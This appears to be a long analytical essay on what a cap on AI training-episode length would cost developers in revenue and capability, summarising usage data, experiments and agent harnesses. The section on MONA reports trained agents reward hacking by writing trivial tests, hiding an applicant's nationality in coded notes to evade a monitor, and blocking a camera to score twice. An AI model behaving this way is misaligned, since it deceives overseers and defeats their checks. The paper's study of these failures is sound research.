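Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how long Claude Code works in a single turn. A turn begins when the agent starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026.

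Nearly all turns were short, but the longest were getting longer quickly. Because long turns use more tokens, they can earn much more than one-thousandth of the revenue even if only one turn in a thousand is long. Suppose that 999 turns last one minute on average and the thousandth lasts 90 minutes. If token use is proportional to time, the long turn accounts for about 8% of all tokens. If it also keeps five subagents busy throughout, it accounts for about 35%. These numbers are invented, but they show how very rare runs could matter commercially.

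A turn can also be only part of a job. An engineer might spend a day with Claude Code on one piece of software and answer it every few minutes, which would appear in the data as a hundred short turns. The data cover only Claude Code and end in January, before Anthropic released several newer models. They also measure the use of finished models, so they don't show how long the training episodes were.

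The evidence for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, concerns the size of tasks. OpenAI reported in June 2026 that the share of individual Codex users who submit at least one task estimated to take a person more than eight hours had risen nearly tenfold. An agent might finish such a task in fifty minutes, like the one that added the payment method. The measure also counts a user who submits one large task the same as a user who submits thirty, and it doesn't show whether the agent completed the task or the user paid more. Most of the work could therefore still fit under a one-hour limit on agent time, despite the increase.

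Neither company's usage figures link the length of a run to what the customer paid for it. They also don't show whether a customer needed one long run or would have accepted several short ones with a check in between.

### A formula for the revenue at risk

The missing pieces fit into a simple formula:

E = A × L × U

E, the exposure, is the share of a developer's revenue that a cap puts at risk. A is the share of revenue that comes from agents. L is the share of agent revenue that comes from runs longer than the cap, and U is the share of the revenue from those runs that comes from work substitutes cannot do. The main substitute is a model trained on short episodes, with software that keeps it working through a long job.

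Suppose that agents bring in 70% of revenue, that 30% of this comes from runs beyond the cap, and that substitutes can serve half of those. Then

E = 0.70 × 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.105

or 10.5%. On Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, that would be about $1.8 billion. All three percentages are assumptions chosen to show the method, not estimates from anyone's accounts. The table changes them.

| Assumption | A | L | U | Exposure | Third-quarter revenue at risk |
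|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 70% | 30% | 50% | 10.5% | $1.8 billion |
| Agents earn only Claude Code's February share | 18% | 30% | 50% | 2.7% | $0.5 billion |
| Long runs earn little | 70% | 8% | 50% | 2.8% | $0.5 billion |
| Long runs earn most agent revenue | 70% | 70% | 50% | 24.5% | $4.2 billion |
| Substitutes serve nearly everything | 70% | 30% | 10% | 2.1% | $0.4 billion |
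| Substitutes serve very little | 70% | 30% | 90% | 18.9% | $3.2 billion |
| All three are high | 90% | 70% | 90% | 56.7% | $9.6 billion |

Halving any of the three factors halves the result, but adding the same number of percentage points to each has different effects. In the example, adding ten points to the agent share raises exposure by 1.5 points, adding ten to U raises it by 2.1, and adding ten to L raises it by 3.5. L, the share of agent revenue that comes from long runs, is therefore the most useful number to find out, and probably the one outsiders know least about.

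L also depends on the length of the cap. With a one-hour cap, an L of 30% is at least conceivable if the longest runs use many subagents. With a cap of a week or a month, the range that Rohin Shah expects developers to stay within anyway, L is presumably close to zero today, since OpenAI presented a run of more than 24 hours as noteworthy in late 2025. A cap that long would cost developers almost nothing at first and more as customers' jobs became longer. It would therefore be easy to adopt, but the first few years would provide very little evidence about whether developers would keep it once it cost more.

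The formula counts only spending on the long runs themselves. The loss would be larger if a customer moved all its work to a competitor because of those runs.

### Reasons to expect a smaller or larger share

Much of the evidence suggests that only a modest share of revenue depends on long autonomous runs for now. The median turn lasts 45 seconds, which is consistent with a lot of demand for short, supervised work. Office workers who don't write code spend little, even though Cowork can carry out jobs with many steps. Even the largest companies have barely begun to spend. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports that more than half of the Fortune 500 pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year, yet its services made up less than 0.1% of those customers' total expenses in the third quarter. These companies could increase their spending many times over by having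 more employees use Anthropic's services for ordinary short tasks.

Falling costs also reduce what Anthropic earns from each long job. Anthropic claims in the filing that Claude Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5. If an overnight job that cost a customer $100 now costs about $60, Anthropic must sell two-thirds more such jobs to earn the same amount. Customers may well buy that many more, since lower prices make new uses worthwhile. But the 40% figure is an average that doesn't separate long tasks from short ones.

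The effect of competition from cheaper models is less clear. Fried describes buying Anthropic's shares as partly a bet that its models will stay good enough to justify premium prices while cheaper alternatives improve. Many of Anthropic's customers pay by use, without multi-year commitments, so they can move their spending quickly. If they moved long jobs to cheaper models, the revenue from long runs that a cap could threaten would shrink. It seems at least as likely that they would move short, easy jobs first and keep paying for an expensive model for long, difficult ones. In that case total revenue would fall, but L would rise.

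The third-quarter slowdown doesn't show which of these is happening. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi's newsletter commentary on the prospectus, links the slowdown mainly to a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with competitors' in practical use, and mentions claims that demand is seasonal. This is a plausible reading by one close observer, but it doesn't distinguish long jobs from short ones.

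Developers may also not want some of the revenue at stake. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, came from customers who broke its policies or terms of service. Some outside experts suspect that much of this revenue came from distillation, and long trajectories like those in the *KLong* experiment are valuable to a competitor for that purpose. A cap that made Claude worse at long jobs would drive away some of these customers too, and Anthropic would have less reason to mind losing them.

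### What the loss would do to profits and growth

A 10.5% loss of revenue could reduce profits by a much larger percentage. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million on revenue of $11.555 billion. Losing 10.5% of that revenue, or about $1.2 billion, would have turned the profit into a loss of roughly $240 million if costs had stayed the same.

Many of the costs would stay the same, because Anthropic has committed to buying computing capacity years ahead, with minimum payments it owes regardless of use. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) puts its long-term commitments at $900.9 billion, mostly for computing, with about half due by the end of 2030. Spread evenly, that half is more than $100 billion a year, while third-quarter revenue annualizes to about $68 billion. Anthropic held more than $130 billion in cash and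 short-term investments in June, so it has room for mistakes, but it can't meet these commitments comfortably without much more revenue.

The effect would be milder while capacity is scarce. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on computing capacity rented under short-term commitments, at prices well above those in its long contracts. This was one of the two main reasons it gave for an operating loss of $567 million; the other was a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations. With fewer long jobs to run, it might have rented less of the expensive capacity or sold the capacity to other customers. Its profit would then have fallen by less than its revenue, perhaps by much less.

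Growth is the larger commercial argument against a cap. According to Fried, the venture capital firm Theory Ventures calculated before the offering that a valuation of $2 trillion would require growth of 50%. If that meant 50% a year and Anthropic sustained it for four years from the third quarter's pace, revenue in 2030 would be running at about $340 billion a year, and the 10.5% at risk would be $36 billion. That share could also rise. If the revenue at risk doubled every year and the rest grew by 30% a year, after four years the revenue at risk would be 16 times as large and the rest 2.9 times as large, raising the share at risk from 10.5% to about 40%.

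Nobody knows whether long runs will grow that much faster than everything else. Anthropic's description of agents that work on a goal for a long time suggests that it hopes they will, and Claude Code's longest turns have been getting longer, which fits with that hope. A developer deciding on a cap on training episode length would probably underestimate what it is giving up if it went by this quarter's revenue, and could easily overestimate it if it believed its own sales pitch.

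The formula also leaves out the developer's own use of its agents. In September 2026, Claude models wrote 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase, by the company's count, and the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024, though lines of code are a poor measure of useful work. This internal use adds nothing to revenue. But if a cap made its agents worse at long engineering jobs, the company would develop its next models more slowly, even if customers noticed no difference.

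## What a cap costs in capability

The revenue and engineering speed a developer would lose under a training-horizon cap depend on how much worse its models would be at long jobs. Tests on short jobs can understate the loss, because a difference in reliability that is barely noticeable over ten steps may determine whether a job of several hundred steps succeeds.

### How small errors add up

Suppose an agent gets each step of a job right with probability p, regardless of how the earlier steps went, and that any mistake ruins the job. The chance of finishing n steps is then pⁿ. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange this to find the length H that the agent completes with success rate s:

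H = ln(s) / ln(p)

An agent with p = 0.999 has an even chance of completing 693 steps, while one with p = 0.998 has an even chance of completing only 346. On ten-step tasks the two would score 99.0% and 98.0%, a difference a developer could easily miss. When p is close to 1, the 50% length is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so a cap that doubled the error rate would halve that length.

The length also depends heavily on how reliable the customer needs the agent to be. With p at 0.999, the agent can complete 693 steps with 50% reliability, but only about 10 steps with 99% reliability.

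Sinha and colleagues then tested whether real models behave as the formula assumes. They gave each model a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn the model received one word, looked up its number, added it to a running total and reported the new total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge, so a wrong total means the model failed to carry out a known procedure. The models had between 4 billion and 32 billion parameters, and all but the smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half its runs within 15 turns. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% would take 69 turns to reach that point.

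The models became less accurate as they went on, so the assumption of constant accuracy failed. To find out why, the team rewrote the conversation history so that a chosen share of the earlier totals was wrong. Even with a fully correct history, accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level, which suggests that the length of the history caused some of the decline. Accuracy dropped further as the share of wrong totals rose. Sinha and colleagues call this effect, in which a model makes more mistakes when its history contains its own earlier ones, self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion parameters handled a long, correct history almost perfectly but still got worse when the history contained errors.

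Versions of Qwen3 that reason before answering did not show this effect, even when every earlier total was wrong. One possible explanation is that reinforcement learning rewards correct answers, while ordinary text prediction rewards continuing the existing pattern. Another is that these models no longer see their earlier reasoning when they start a new turn. If reinforcement learning is the cause, a cap might leave much of the benefit intact, because a single reasoned answer makes a short episode. In a version of the task that supplied all the words at once, the longest list that GPT-5 could add up with at least 80% accuracy was 2,176 words, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet. These figures show how much two leading models can differ on a task that looks trivial, but both models date from 2025, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones.

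The formula also overstates the risk of failure because it treats every mistake as fatal. A coding agent can run the tests, notice a failure and repair it. If the agent makes a mistake on 0.2% of steps but catches half of them in time, only 0.1% of steps do lasting damage, and its 50% length rises from 346 steps to 693. Long episodes may be good practice for noticing and repairing mistakes, because a five-minute episode often ends before an early mistake has caused any trouble. This complicates the safety case for a cap, since going back and trying again is close to the persistence that supporters of a cap worry about.

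Longer jobs also bring different kinds of mistakes. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, collected more than 3,100 trajectories from GPT-5 variants and Claude models working on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. They measured a task's length by the fewest actions an ideal agent would need, such as 8 to find and buy wireless headphones for under $200. Wasted actions therefore don't make a task count as longer. As the tasks grew, poor planning and forgotten constraints came to dominate the failures. One agent moving a database, for example, deleted the backup before it had finished transferring the data.

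Another language model sorted the failures into types. The team compared its labels with human ones on only 40 trajectories and found strong agreement. Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models alone won't fix these problems and that agents need better methods for planning, memory and control. They tested only finished models, so their results don't show whether those methods should include longer training episodes.

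### Experiments that vary training length

A few published experiments vary the length of training tasks while keeping the model the same. They all use small models, and their longest tasks are short by commercial standards.

In *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) chained primary-school maths questions into long problems. In one chain, a babysitter's earnings determine the price of a wallet, and the money still needed for the wallet determines how many pages someone writes in a letter. The training program scored only the final answer. The team trained Qwen-2.5-3B, a model with about 3 billion parameters, on single questions first, then on chains of two, and so on up to five. They tested the model after each stage, in effect testing a series of caps on chain length.

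Before this training, the model got 82.8% of single questions right. If its errors had been independent, it would have solved 68.5% of chains of two, but it solved 35.1%. Training on single questions did little for longer chains, and accuracy on chains of five fell from 3.6% to 2.1%. It rose to 6.3% after the stage with chains of two, 8.6% after the stage with chains of three, and 9.2% and 9.8% after the two later stages. Stopping at chains of three would therefore have kept about four-fifths of the final improvement over the untrained model.

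Each stage also added more training, so this series probably exaggerates the effect of length. In a fairer comparison, a model trained only on single questions, with as much computing power as the full sequence used, scored 3.9% on chains of five, still far below 9.8%. A strict cap greatly reduced capability in this experiment, while a looser one reduced it only a little.

Results for web browsing are similar. *Thinking vs. Doing* (Shen, Bai and colleagues, 2025) trained Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model to complete tasks on real websites. The training kept only successful attempts and made the actions in them more likely. One version of the model was limited to 10 steps per attempt, another to 30, and a third had its limit raised from 10 to 30 during training. The 10-step version succeeded on 59.1% of 427 test tasks, and the version with the rising limit succeeded on 64.8%. The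 version that started with 30 steps succeeded on only 45.2%, compared with 55.8% for the model without this training.

Results varied widely between websites, which the averages don't show. On a recipe site, the gradual version succeeded 57.1% of the time, against 25.7% for the version with the 10-step limit. On Amazon, the gradual version succeeded 48.3% of the time, against 74.1%. Shen and colleagues noticed that on some sites the gradual version left for a search engine or another website when the site's own filters would have been enough. So a cap can make a model better at tasks where exploring is mostly unproductive.

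The same team ran a smaller experiment with limits of 5, 10 and 20 steps. The model trained with the 5-step limit often stopped too early when it later had many more steps. A customer who removes every run-time limit may therefore still have an agent that stops after a few minutes with the task unfinished.

*AgentGym-RL* (Xi, Huang et al., 2025) reports a comparable pattern for Qwen2.5 models that answer questions with a search engine. Training with up to 10 turns raised the reward quickly but then collapsed. Training with 5 turns was stable but levelled off, and gradually increasing the number of turns gave the best final result. The table compares the three experiments.

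| Model and task | Before training | Short limit | Long limit from the start | Limit raised gradually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B, chains of five maths questions | 3.6% | 3.9% (one question) | 1.5% (five questions) | 9.8% (one to five) |
| Gemma 3 12B, tasks on real websites | 55.8% | 59.1% (10 steps) | 45.2% (30 steps) | 64.8% (10 to 30 steps) |
| Qwen2.5, questions answered with a search engine | – | Stable, then levels off (5 turns) | Fast start, then collapse (10 turns) | Highest in the end |

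In all three experiments, the best method was to start with short tasks and gradually lengthen them, and a cap would rule out the longer tasks. Stopping early reduced performance noticeably but not severely. Training on long tasks from the start did worse than training under a cap would have. *KLong* also raises its time limits gradually, but with much longer tasks.

We can't infer a percentage loss for commercial agents from this table. Thirty steps on a website or five school questions are much shorter than a job that takes all night. The loss could be smaller, because larger models may carry over more of what they learn on short tasks to long ones, or larger, because planning a week of work may involve skills that no one-hour task exercises.

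### Why long episodes are expensive to learn from

Training on long episodes from the start gives poor results because an outcome reward yields one score per episode, however long the episode is. The payment job used 600,000 tokens and produced only one score. With the same number of tokens, a developer could run thirty tasks of 20,000 tokens each and get thirty scores.

Many of the scores on long tasks also produce no learning. If all eight attempts in a group fail, every score equals the group average, so the model isn't updated. An agent that succeeds half the time gets eight identical scores in fewer than 1% of groups, but one that succeeds 1% of the time fails all eight attempts in 92% of groups. An agent that gets each step right 99.9% of the time has about a 1% chance of completing a task of 4,600 steps, so most of the computing power spent on tasks that long would be wasted.

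Even when an attempt succeeds, the result doesn't show which of the program's hundreds of actions mattered. Shen and colleagues saw the effects of this problem in their model with a 20-step limit. It at first learned to associate high rewards with going back a page or clicking on random links, and it took several rounds of training to recover. Such errors average out over enough attempts, but the longer the attempts are, the fewer a developer can run.

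Long episodes also slow training. If each update has to wait for a ten-hour attempt, the developer can make about two updates a day, compared with 144 for ten-minute attempts. It can keep its machines busy with other attempts in the meantime, but the attempts that finish last then come from an older version of the model, and learning from outdated attempts tends to be less stable.

Motwani and colleagues analyse the gradual method mathematically. In their model, the number of attempts needed for a useful update grows exponentially with the number of steps if training starts at the full task length. If the developer lengthens the tasks gradually and makes sure that the AI masters each stage, the number of attempts grows only in proportion to the number of steps. Scoring every step separately has the same effect. But they assume that training on shorter tasks cannot improve the skills specific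 to longer ones. That assumption already implies that a cap would do harm, so their analysis isn't evidence that it would.

In another experiment, the same team replaced some of the long problems with short ones, keeping the total number fixed. When the shift was mild, the model reached about the same accuracy but needed more training computation. A rich developer may therefore be able to make up for part of the capability lost to a cap by buying more computation.

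All of this supports the view that a moderate cap would reduce capability only a little. A developer with a limited budget would want to spend most of it on tasks that its model can complete reasonably often. A cap somewhat above the length of most of those tasks would rule out only training that wasn't worthwhile anyway.

The argument gets weaker as models improve. Once an agent can complete ten-hour jobs about half the time, ten-hour episodes produce a useful mix of successes and failures, though each score still takes a lot of computing power. A one-hour cap would then exclude the tasks the model could learn the most from.

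### What short training windows can hide

A cap might prevent some learning entirely, not just slow it down. The results of some decisions appear only after a long time, and training that stops earlier may never reveal which choice was right. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nidadala and Guthi, 2026) proves that this can happen even with unlimited data when training uses fixed-length pieces of episodes instead of whole ones, which the paper calls horizon reduction.

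In Nidadala and Guthi's simplest example, an agent turns left or right at the start and then walks along a chain of steps with no further choices. At the end it gets a reward of 1 if it turned left and 0 if it turned right. The learner sees only pieces of the walk that include neither the turn nor the reward. These pieces all look the same, so no algorithm can learn from them that turning left was better. A variant has two separate paths that the learner can't tell apart because of how it represents them. They call a problem "H-sufficient" when two strategies with different total rewards never look identical in pieces of length H.

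In another of their examples, the agent can take or decline one point at each step, and taking even one triggers a large penalty at the end. With eleven steps and a penalty of 100, an agent that takes every point finishes with −89, while one that declines them all finishes with 0. Training that counts only the rewards before the penalty favours the agent that takes every point.

These proofs concern *offline* reinforcement learning, in which the learner works from a fixed set of recorded episodes and can't try anything new. Their conclusion that no learner could succeed therefore doesn't carry over to capped training of language models. The example with the left and right turns depends on someone having cut the decisive action out of the recordings, whereas a language-model agent training under a cap makes its own attempts from the starting prompt and usually has its earlier actions in view.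 Its developer can also write a short task in which the same decision has visible results within the hour. And a model trained on thousands of discussions of database design may already be able to recognise a bad design without working with it for a week.

The penalty example carries over better because it depends on which rewards count, not on where the data came from. Suppose an agent has one hour to add a feature to a program and scores well if the tests pass. It may learn to write code that passes the tests but that nobody can extend afterwards, much as the hopping robot learned to throw itself forward at the end of its episode.

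Even in the offline setting, the loss can occur but doesn't always. Nidadala and Guthi cite 2025 work by Park and colleagues, which found that horizon reduction helped scale up learning on difficult offline benchmarks. Nidadala and Guthi's own problems are small and deliberately constructed, so they can prove that such failures exist but not how often a commercial agent would encounter one.

### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

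If a decision pays off too late for the training window, someone can judge it at the time. Google DeepMind researchers built a training method on this idea, with Rohin Shah as the senior author. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, start from the way ordinary reinforcement learning works: it trains an agent to pick the action with the highest expected total of present and future rewards. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", drops the future rewards and adds a judgement in their place. The agent learns to pick the action a in situation s that maximises

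r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the job. A person could give the estimate, or another model, or even a prediction market. It must not depend on what actually happened after the action. In terms of the cap, MONA limits the delay of the reward to one step, where a step ends as soon as the agent receives a reward or a response from its surroundings.

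In the main experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, but not on whether they covered the problem properly. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learned to write correct tests that all had the same answer, so that trivial code would pass. Its training reward was high, but its code did badly on separate, high-quality tests. MONA gave the test-writing step no credit for the later reward, so training did not favor easy tests. The resulting agent had a lower training reward but did much better on the separate tests.

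In a second experiment with the same model, the agent assessed loan applications in which the applicant's nationality affected how well the loan performed. A monitor checked the agent's notes for references to nationality. With ordinary training, the agent learned to hide the nationality in its notes as a code and use it in the decision. A third experiment, with simple agents on a grid, allowed longer episodes. The agent could earn a reward by delivering a block in view of a camera, and ordinary training taught it to obstruct the camera first so that it could score twice. MONA prevented the cheating in both experiments.

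It did so without having to detect the cheating. Farquhar and colleagues also found that the agent learned to behave better when the overseer had better foresight, although even fairly noisy foresight could work well. Multi-step cheating could come back when the approval depended on later outcomes.

Training with MONA loses any good strategy that the overseer can't recognise as good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo, the Go program that beat Lee Sedol. Its 37th move in their second game looked like a blunder to top players, who only later saw that it was brilliant. An overseer scoring each move at the time would have marked it down, and a program trained on those scores would probably not have learned to play it. In the programming experiment, MONA lost only false success, and the real quality of the work went up. But two-step tasks can't show how much real quality would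 be lost over a day of research. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against training the systems of the time with MONA, because they thought the harm those systems could do was still limited.

Far-sighted approval also requires many judgements. If an overseer rated each of the 400 tool calls in the payment job, a group of eight attempts would need 3,200 ratings. Another model would presumably have to do most of the rating, which would introduce errors and add computing costs. In return, the agent would get feedback on every call instead of one score at the end. Motwani and colleagues found this remedy for sparse rewards as effective as lengthening tasks gradually, so far-sighted approval could recover some of the capability that a cap takes away.

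MONA's results should not be credited to a training-horizon cap. Both tricks that the language models learned took two steps, which fit easily in a ten-minute episode. A developer who capped episodes at one hour but otherwise trained normally would lose capability and still have the rigged tests. MONA also doesn't prevent some problems, such as a chatbot flattering its users, because a single flattering answer can earn a high reward immediately.

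### From lost capability to lost time

Developers often think about capability in terms of how many months one company is ahead of another. METR's time horizons allow a rough conversion, because they have grown roughly exponentially. If the horizon doubles every D months, then after t months it has grown from H₀ to

H₀ × 2^(t/D)

Suppose a cap multiplies the horizon by a factor f, so that f = 0.5 means the capped model can do jobs half as long. To reach the uncapped model's current level, the capped developer has to wait until growth has made up for that factor. This takes

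delay = D × log₂(1/f)

months. With D = 4, a cap that halves the horizon costs 4 months. One that cuts it to a quarter costs 8 months, and one that takes away a tenth of it costs about 18 days.

METR estimated in 2025 that the doubling time was 7 months, as Sinha and colleagues note. A doubling time of 4 months therefore assumes faster progress. The table shows the delay for both.

| Horizon that remains under the cap (f) | Delay if D = 4 | Delay if D = 7 |
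|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.6 months | 1.1 months |
| 75% | 1.7 months | 2.9 months |
| 50% | 4 months | 7 months |
| 25% | 8 months | 14 months |
| 10% | 13.3 months | 23.3 months |

The same loss of capability equals fewer months of progress when progress is fast, although each month may also matter more to a customer then. Converting the loss to months leaves out any capability a harness could recover by splitting a long job into pieces.

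The hard part is finding f. It can't be worked out from a drop of a few points on a benchmark, because the benchmark usually mixes tasks of many lengths. The maths chains are an exception, since Motwani and colleagues report accuracy for each length. If we interpolate linearly between neighbouring lengths, the model trained on chains of up to five questions falls to 50% accuracy at about 2.4 questions, while the one trained only on single questions, with the same computing power, does so at about 1.7. So f is roughly 0.73, and with D = 4 the delay would be just under two months. After the stage with chains of two, f is already about 0.93, which would mean a delay of less than two weeks.

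Applying these figures to a commercial agent would be unwise, because they come from a 3-billion-parameter model doing school maths, while METR's growth rate describes much larger models working on software. Still, the same loss can look large on one measure and small on another. On chains of five, the single-question model scored less than half as much as the fully trained one, yet the gap in length is worth only a couple of months of growth at METR's rate.

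A proper estimate of the capability lost to a cap would require training two copies of the same frontier model, one with the cap and one without, using equal computing power for reinforcement learning and equally good sets of tasks. The developer would then test both on jobs lasting from minutes to days and compare the job lengths at which each succeeds half the time, and at a higher success rate that customers would accept. No developer is known to have published such a comparison at frontier scale. It would be expensive because it requires paying for a second large training run, and the developer may not want to sell the resulting model.

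One such comparison would still not be enough to measure the cap's long-term effect, because f may change over time. If a cap sets a developer back only once, the delay stays at, say, 4 months. But suppose the horizon doubles every 4 months without the cap and every 6 months with it. After two years, the uncapped horizon is 64 times its starting length and the capped one 16 times, so f is a quarter and the delay is 8 months. After four years, f is one-sixteenth and the delay is 16 months. A developer would therefore have to repeat the comparison on successive models to know whether the delay was constant or growing.

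## Doing long jobs with models trained on short episodes

A customer with a fifteen-hour job may not need a model trained on fifteen-hour episodes. A harness, the ordinary software around a model, can divide the job into pieces short enough for a model trained under a cap on episode length. Developers already use harnesses to run coding projects for days or weeks. The better harnesses work, the more of the capability lost to a cap developers could recover.

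### How a harness divides the work

Suppose the company that wants to move its payment system to a new framework overnight has 20 modules to convert, each taking about 45 minutes. The harness starts from a list of modules that an engineer or an earlier session of the model has written. It opens a new session for the first module. The prompt contains the overall task, that module's code, the interfaces other modules rely on, and short notes from earlier sessions, but none of their conversations.

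When the model stops, the harness runs the module's tests. If they pass, it saves the new code and a record of what changed, then goes on to the next module. If they fail, it restores the old code, adds the error message to the notes and opens another session. After the twentieth module, it tests the whole system. Unlike training across compaction, this loop doesn't update the model.

Success depends heavily on the tests. Suppose a session gets its module right 80% of the time. Without any checks, the chance of 20 correct modules in a row is about 1%. If the tests catch every failure and the harness repeats failed sessions, the job eventually succeeds and takes 25 sessions on average. But if the tests miss one failure in ten, the chance that all 20 modules are sound drops to 61%. With the same tests, a better model that succeeds 90% of the time would raise that chance only to 80%.

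### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) took this approach to an extreme with a system called MAKER. It solves the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2^D − 1 moves, so 20 disks take 1,048,575. MAKER makes a fresh model call for every move. The prompt contains the rules, a strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model returns the next move and the resulting position.

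MAKER has no test for a correct move, so it uses voting. It asks for the same move repeatedly until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If each call is right with probability p, and in the worst case all the wrong calls agree with each other, the chance of getting all s moves right is

(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)^(−s)

With p at 99.9%, the chance of finishing is practically zero if the required lead is one vote, about 35% if it is two, and 99.9% if it is three. The required lead grows only logarithmically with the number of moves. This depends on keeping the pieces tiny, because two calls that each produced a hundred moves would rarely agree on all of them. In the team's analysis, the expected cost rises exponentially with the number of moves per call.

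MAKER also throws away answers that are badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, since these often came from faulty reasoning. With these rules and a required lead of three votes, it solved the 20-disk puzzle without a mistake. It used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that doesn't reason at length before answering. One move took 18 rounds of voting, so mistakes on the same input are not fully independent.

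This is the clearest evidence that carrying out a very long procedure doesn't require a model that can work for a long time. But Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy and the definition of a step themselves. They tested only execution, which they distinguish from insight, meaning ideas about how to solve the problem. They also leave open whether some important problems are infeasible to break into such small steps.

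### Stateless agents for open-ended research

When the job is to make a program as fast as possible, no one can write out the strategy beforehand. *Stateless Language Agents* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) presents a harness for such jobs. Its agents are stateless, meaning they don't keep their conversations from one session to the next. The harness stores every candidate solution with its measured result and builds each new prompt from that store.

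One agent, the Advisor, plans the experiments. At the start of each round it receives the task, the best solution so far and a summary of recent attempts, grouped by approach. The summary distinguishes ideas that ran properly but didn't help from ideas that crashed, so a bug doesn't make a whole approach look hopeless. The Advisor then gives each of three Workers a specific experiment. A Worker sees only the task, its assignment, its own current version of the solution and the result of its last trial. It gets three trials per round, each in a new session. After each trial, an evaluator that the Worker can't alter scores the code, and the harness keeps any improvement.

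The team compared this harness with three recent ones. EvoX evolves both the solutions and its own search strategy. In CORAL, several agents with continuing conversations choose their own experiments and share notes. SwarmResearch has a long-running coordinator that decides which earlier solutions to build on. On each task, every method used the same models and number of tokens. Most runs used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in Codex, and the team repeated one task with Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code.

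The tasks were speeding up a kernel (a short, computation-heavy program) from Anthropic, four large software projects, three kernels for graphics processors, and a cryptographic problem. The table compares the stateless agents with the best of the other three methods at a quarter of the token budget and at the end. Lower is better for the Anthropic kernel, which is measured in processor cycles, and higher is better for the other tasks.

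| Task (full token budget) | Stateless, at 25% | Best other, at 25% | Stateless, at the end | Best other, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic kernel, Codex, mean of three runs (1 billion) | 1,149 cycles | 1,478 | 1,112 | 1,276 |
| Anthropic kernel, Claude Code (1 billion) | 1,079 cycles | 1,174 | 1,039 | 1,130 |
| XML library in assembly language (700 million) | 18.8 | 19.7 | 31.3 | 24.6 |
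| Git in the Zig language (700 million) | 20.4 | 24.3 | 28.8 | 28.0 |
| Dart to Haskell (700 million) | 15.4 | 26.7 | 45.3 | 38.6 |
| Lua compiler (700 million) | 80.2 | 83.0 | 96.2 | 90.7 |
| Graphics kernel: attention (500 million) | 0.706 | 0.710 | 0.763 | 0.710 |
| Graphics kernel: token sorting (500 million) | 0.836 | 0.773 | 0.862 | 0.804 |
| Graphics kernel: normalization (500 million) | 0.377 | 0.377 | 0.393 | 0.386 |
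| Cryptographic problem (200 million) | 48.5 | 44.0 | 59.5 | 58.0 |

The stateless agents finished first on every task, although they trailed on all four software projects at a quarter of the budget. On the Anthropic kernel with Codex, they needed 68 million tokens to match the result the strongest competitor reached after 986 million. The Advisor accounted for about 0.5% of the tokens or less in the runs the team analysed.

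Only the kernel result with Codex comes from repeated runs, in which the worst of three stateless runs beat all nine runs of the other methods. Every other result in the table comes from one run per method, and single runs seem to vary a great deal. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the software projects with 1, 7 and 15 Workers, the Dart to Haskell scores were 14.8, 18.1 and 38.1. All three are below SwarmResearch's 38.6, so the win on that project depends on the one run with three Workers. The XML result is more reliable, because the method won with every number of Workers tested.

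The team also tested which parts of the design mattered. When each Worker could read the full record and everyone else's code, a complete kernel run ended at 1,336 cycles, 224 worse than the normal average. But all the agents in these tests were stateless, so the tests don't isolate the benefit of ending each conversation. A CORAL run on one graphics kernel hints at that benefit. It made its last improvement after 231 million tokens and kept running to a billion, while its agents repeatedly declared their solutions optimal. They made no tool calls in 98% of the last 1,500 sessions. CORAL resumes an agent's old conversation after a restart, so each agent returned to a conversation in which it had already decided to stop.

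Zhang and colleagues suggest developers could use the Worker trials directly as episodes for reinforcement learning, instead of training a model on a full run of up to a billion tokens. Each trial starts from a limited prompt and ends with a score. Their figures imply that a trial used roughly a million tokens, mostly context the model reread at every step, and took perhaps ten minutes on the Anthropic kernel, which would fit easily under a one-hour cap.

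They propose training planners the same way, on the Advisor's assignments and the measured outcomes. This stays within the cap only if the score comes from the next round or so of trials. A developer that rewarded the Advisor for the state of the project two days later would be training with a two-day delay, even if the Advisor's own sessions were short.

### How short the sessions should be

A harness can also divide a job too finely. In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) gave four commercial coding agents up to 100 million tokens per session on 14 optimization problems. They compared each agent's progress with restarting from scratch several times and keeping the best result. To combine results from problems scored differently, they used Elo ratings, the system used in chess. They proved that making ten times as many independent attempts adds exactly 400 points, equivalent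 to winning ten comparisons for every one lost.

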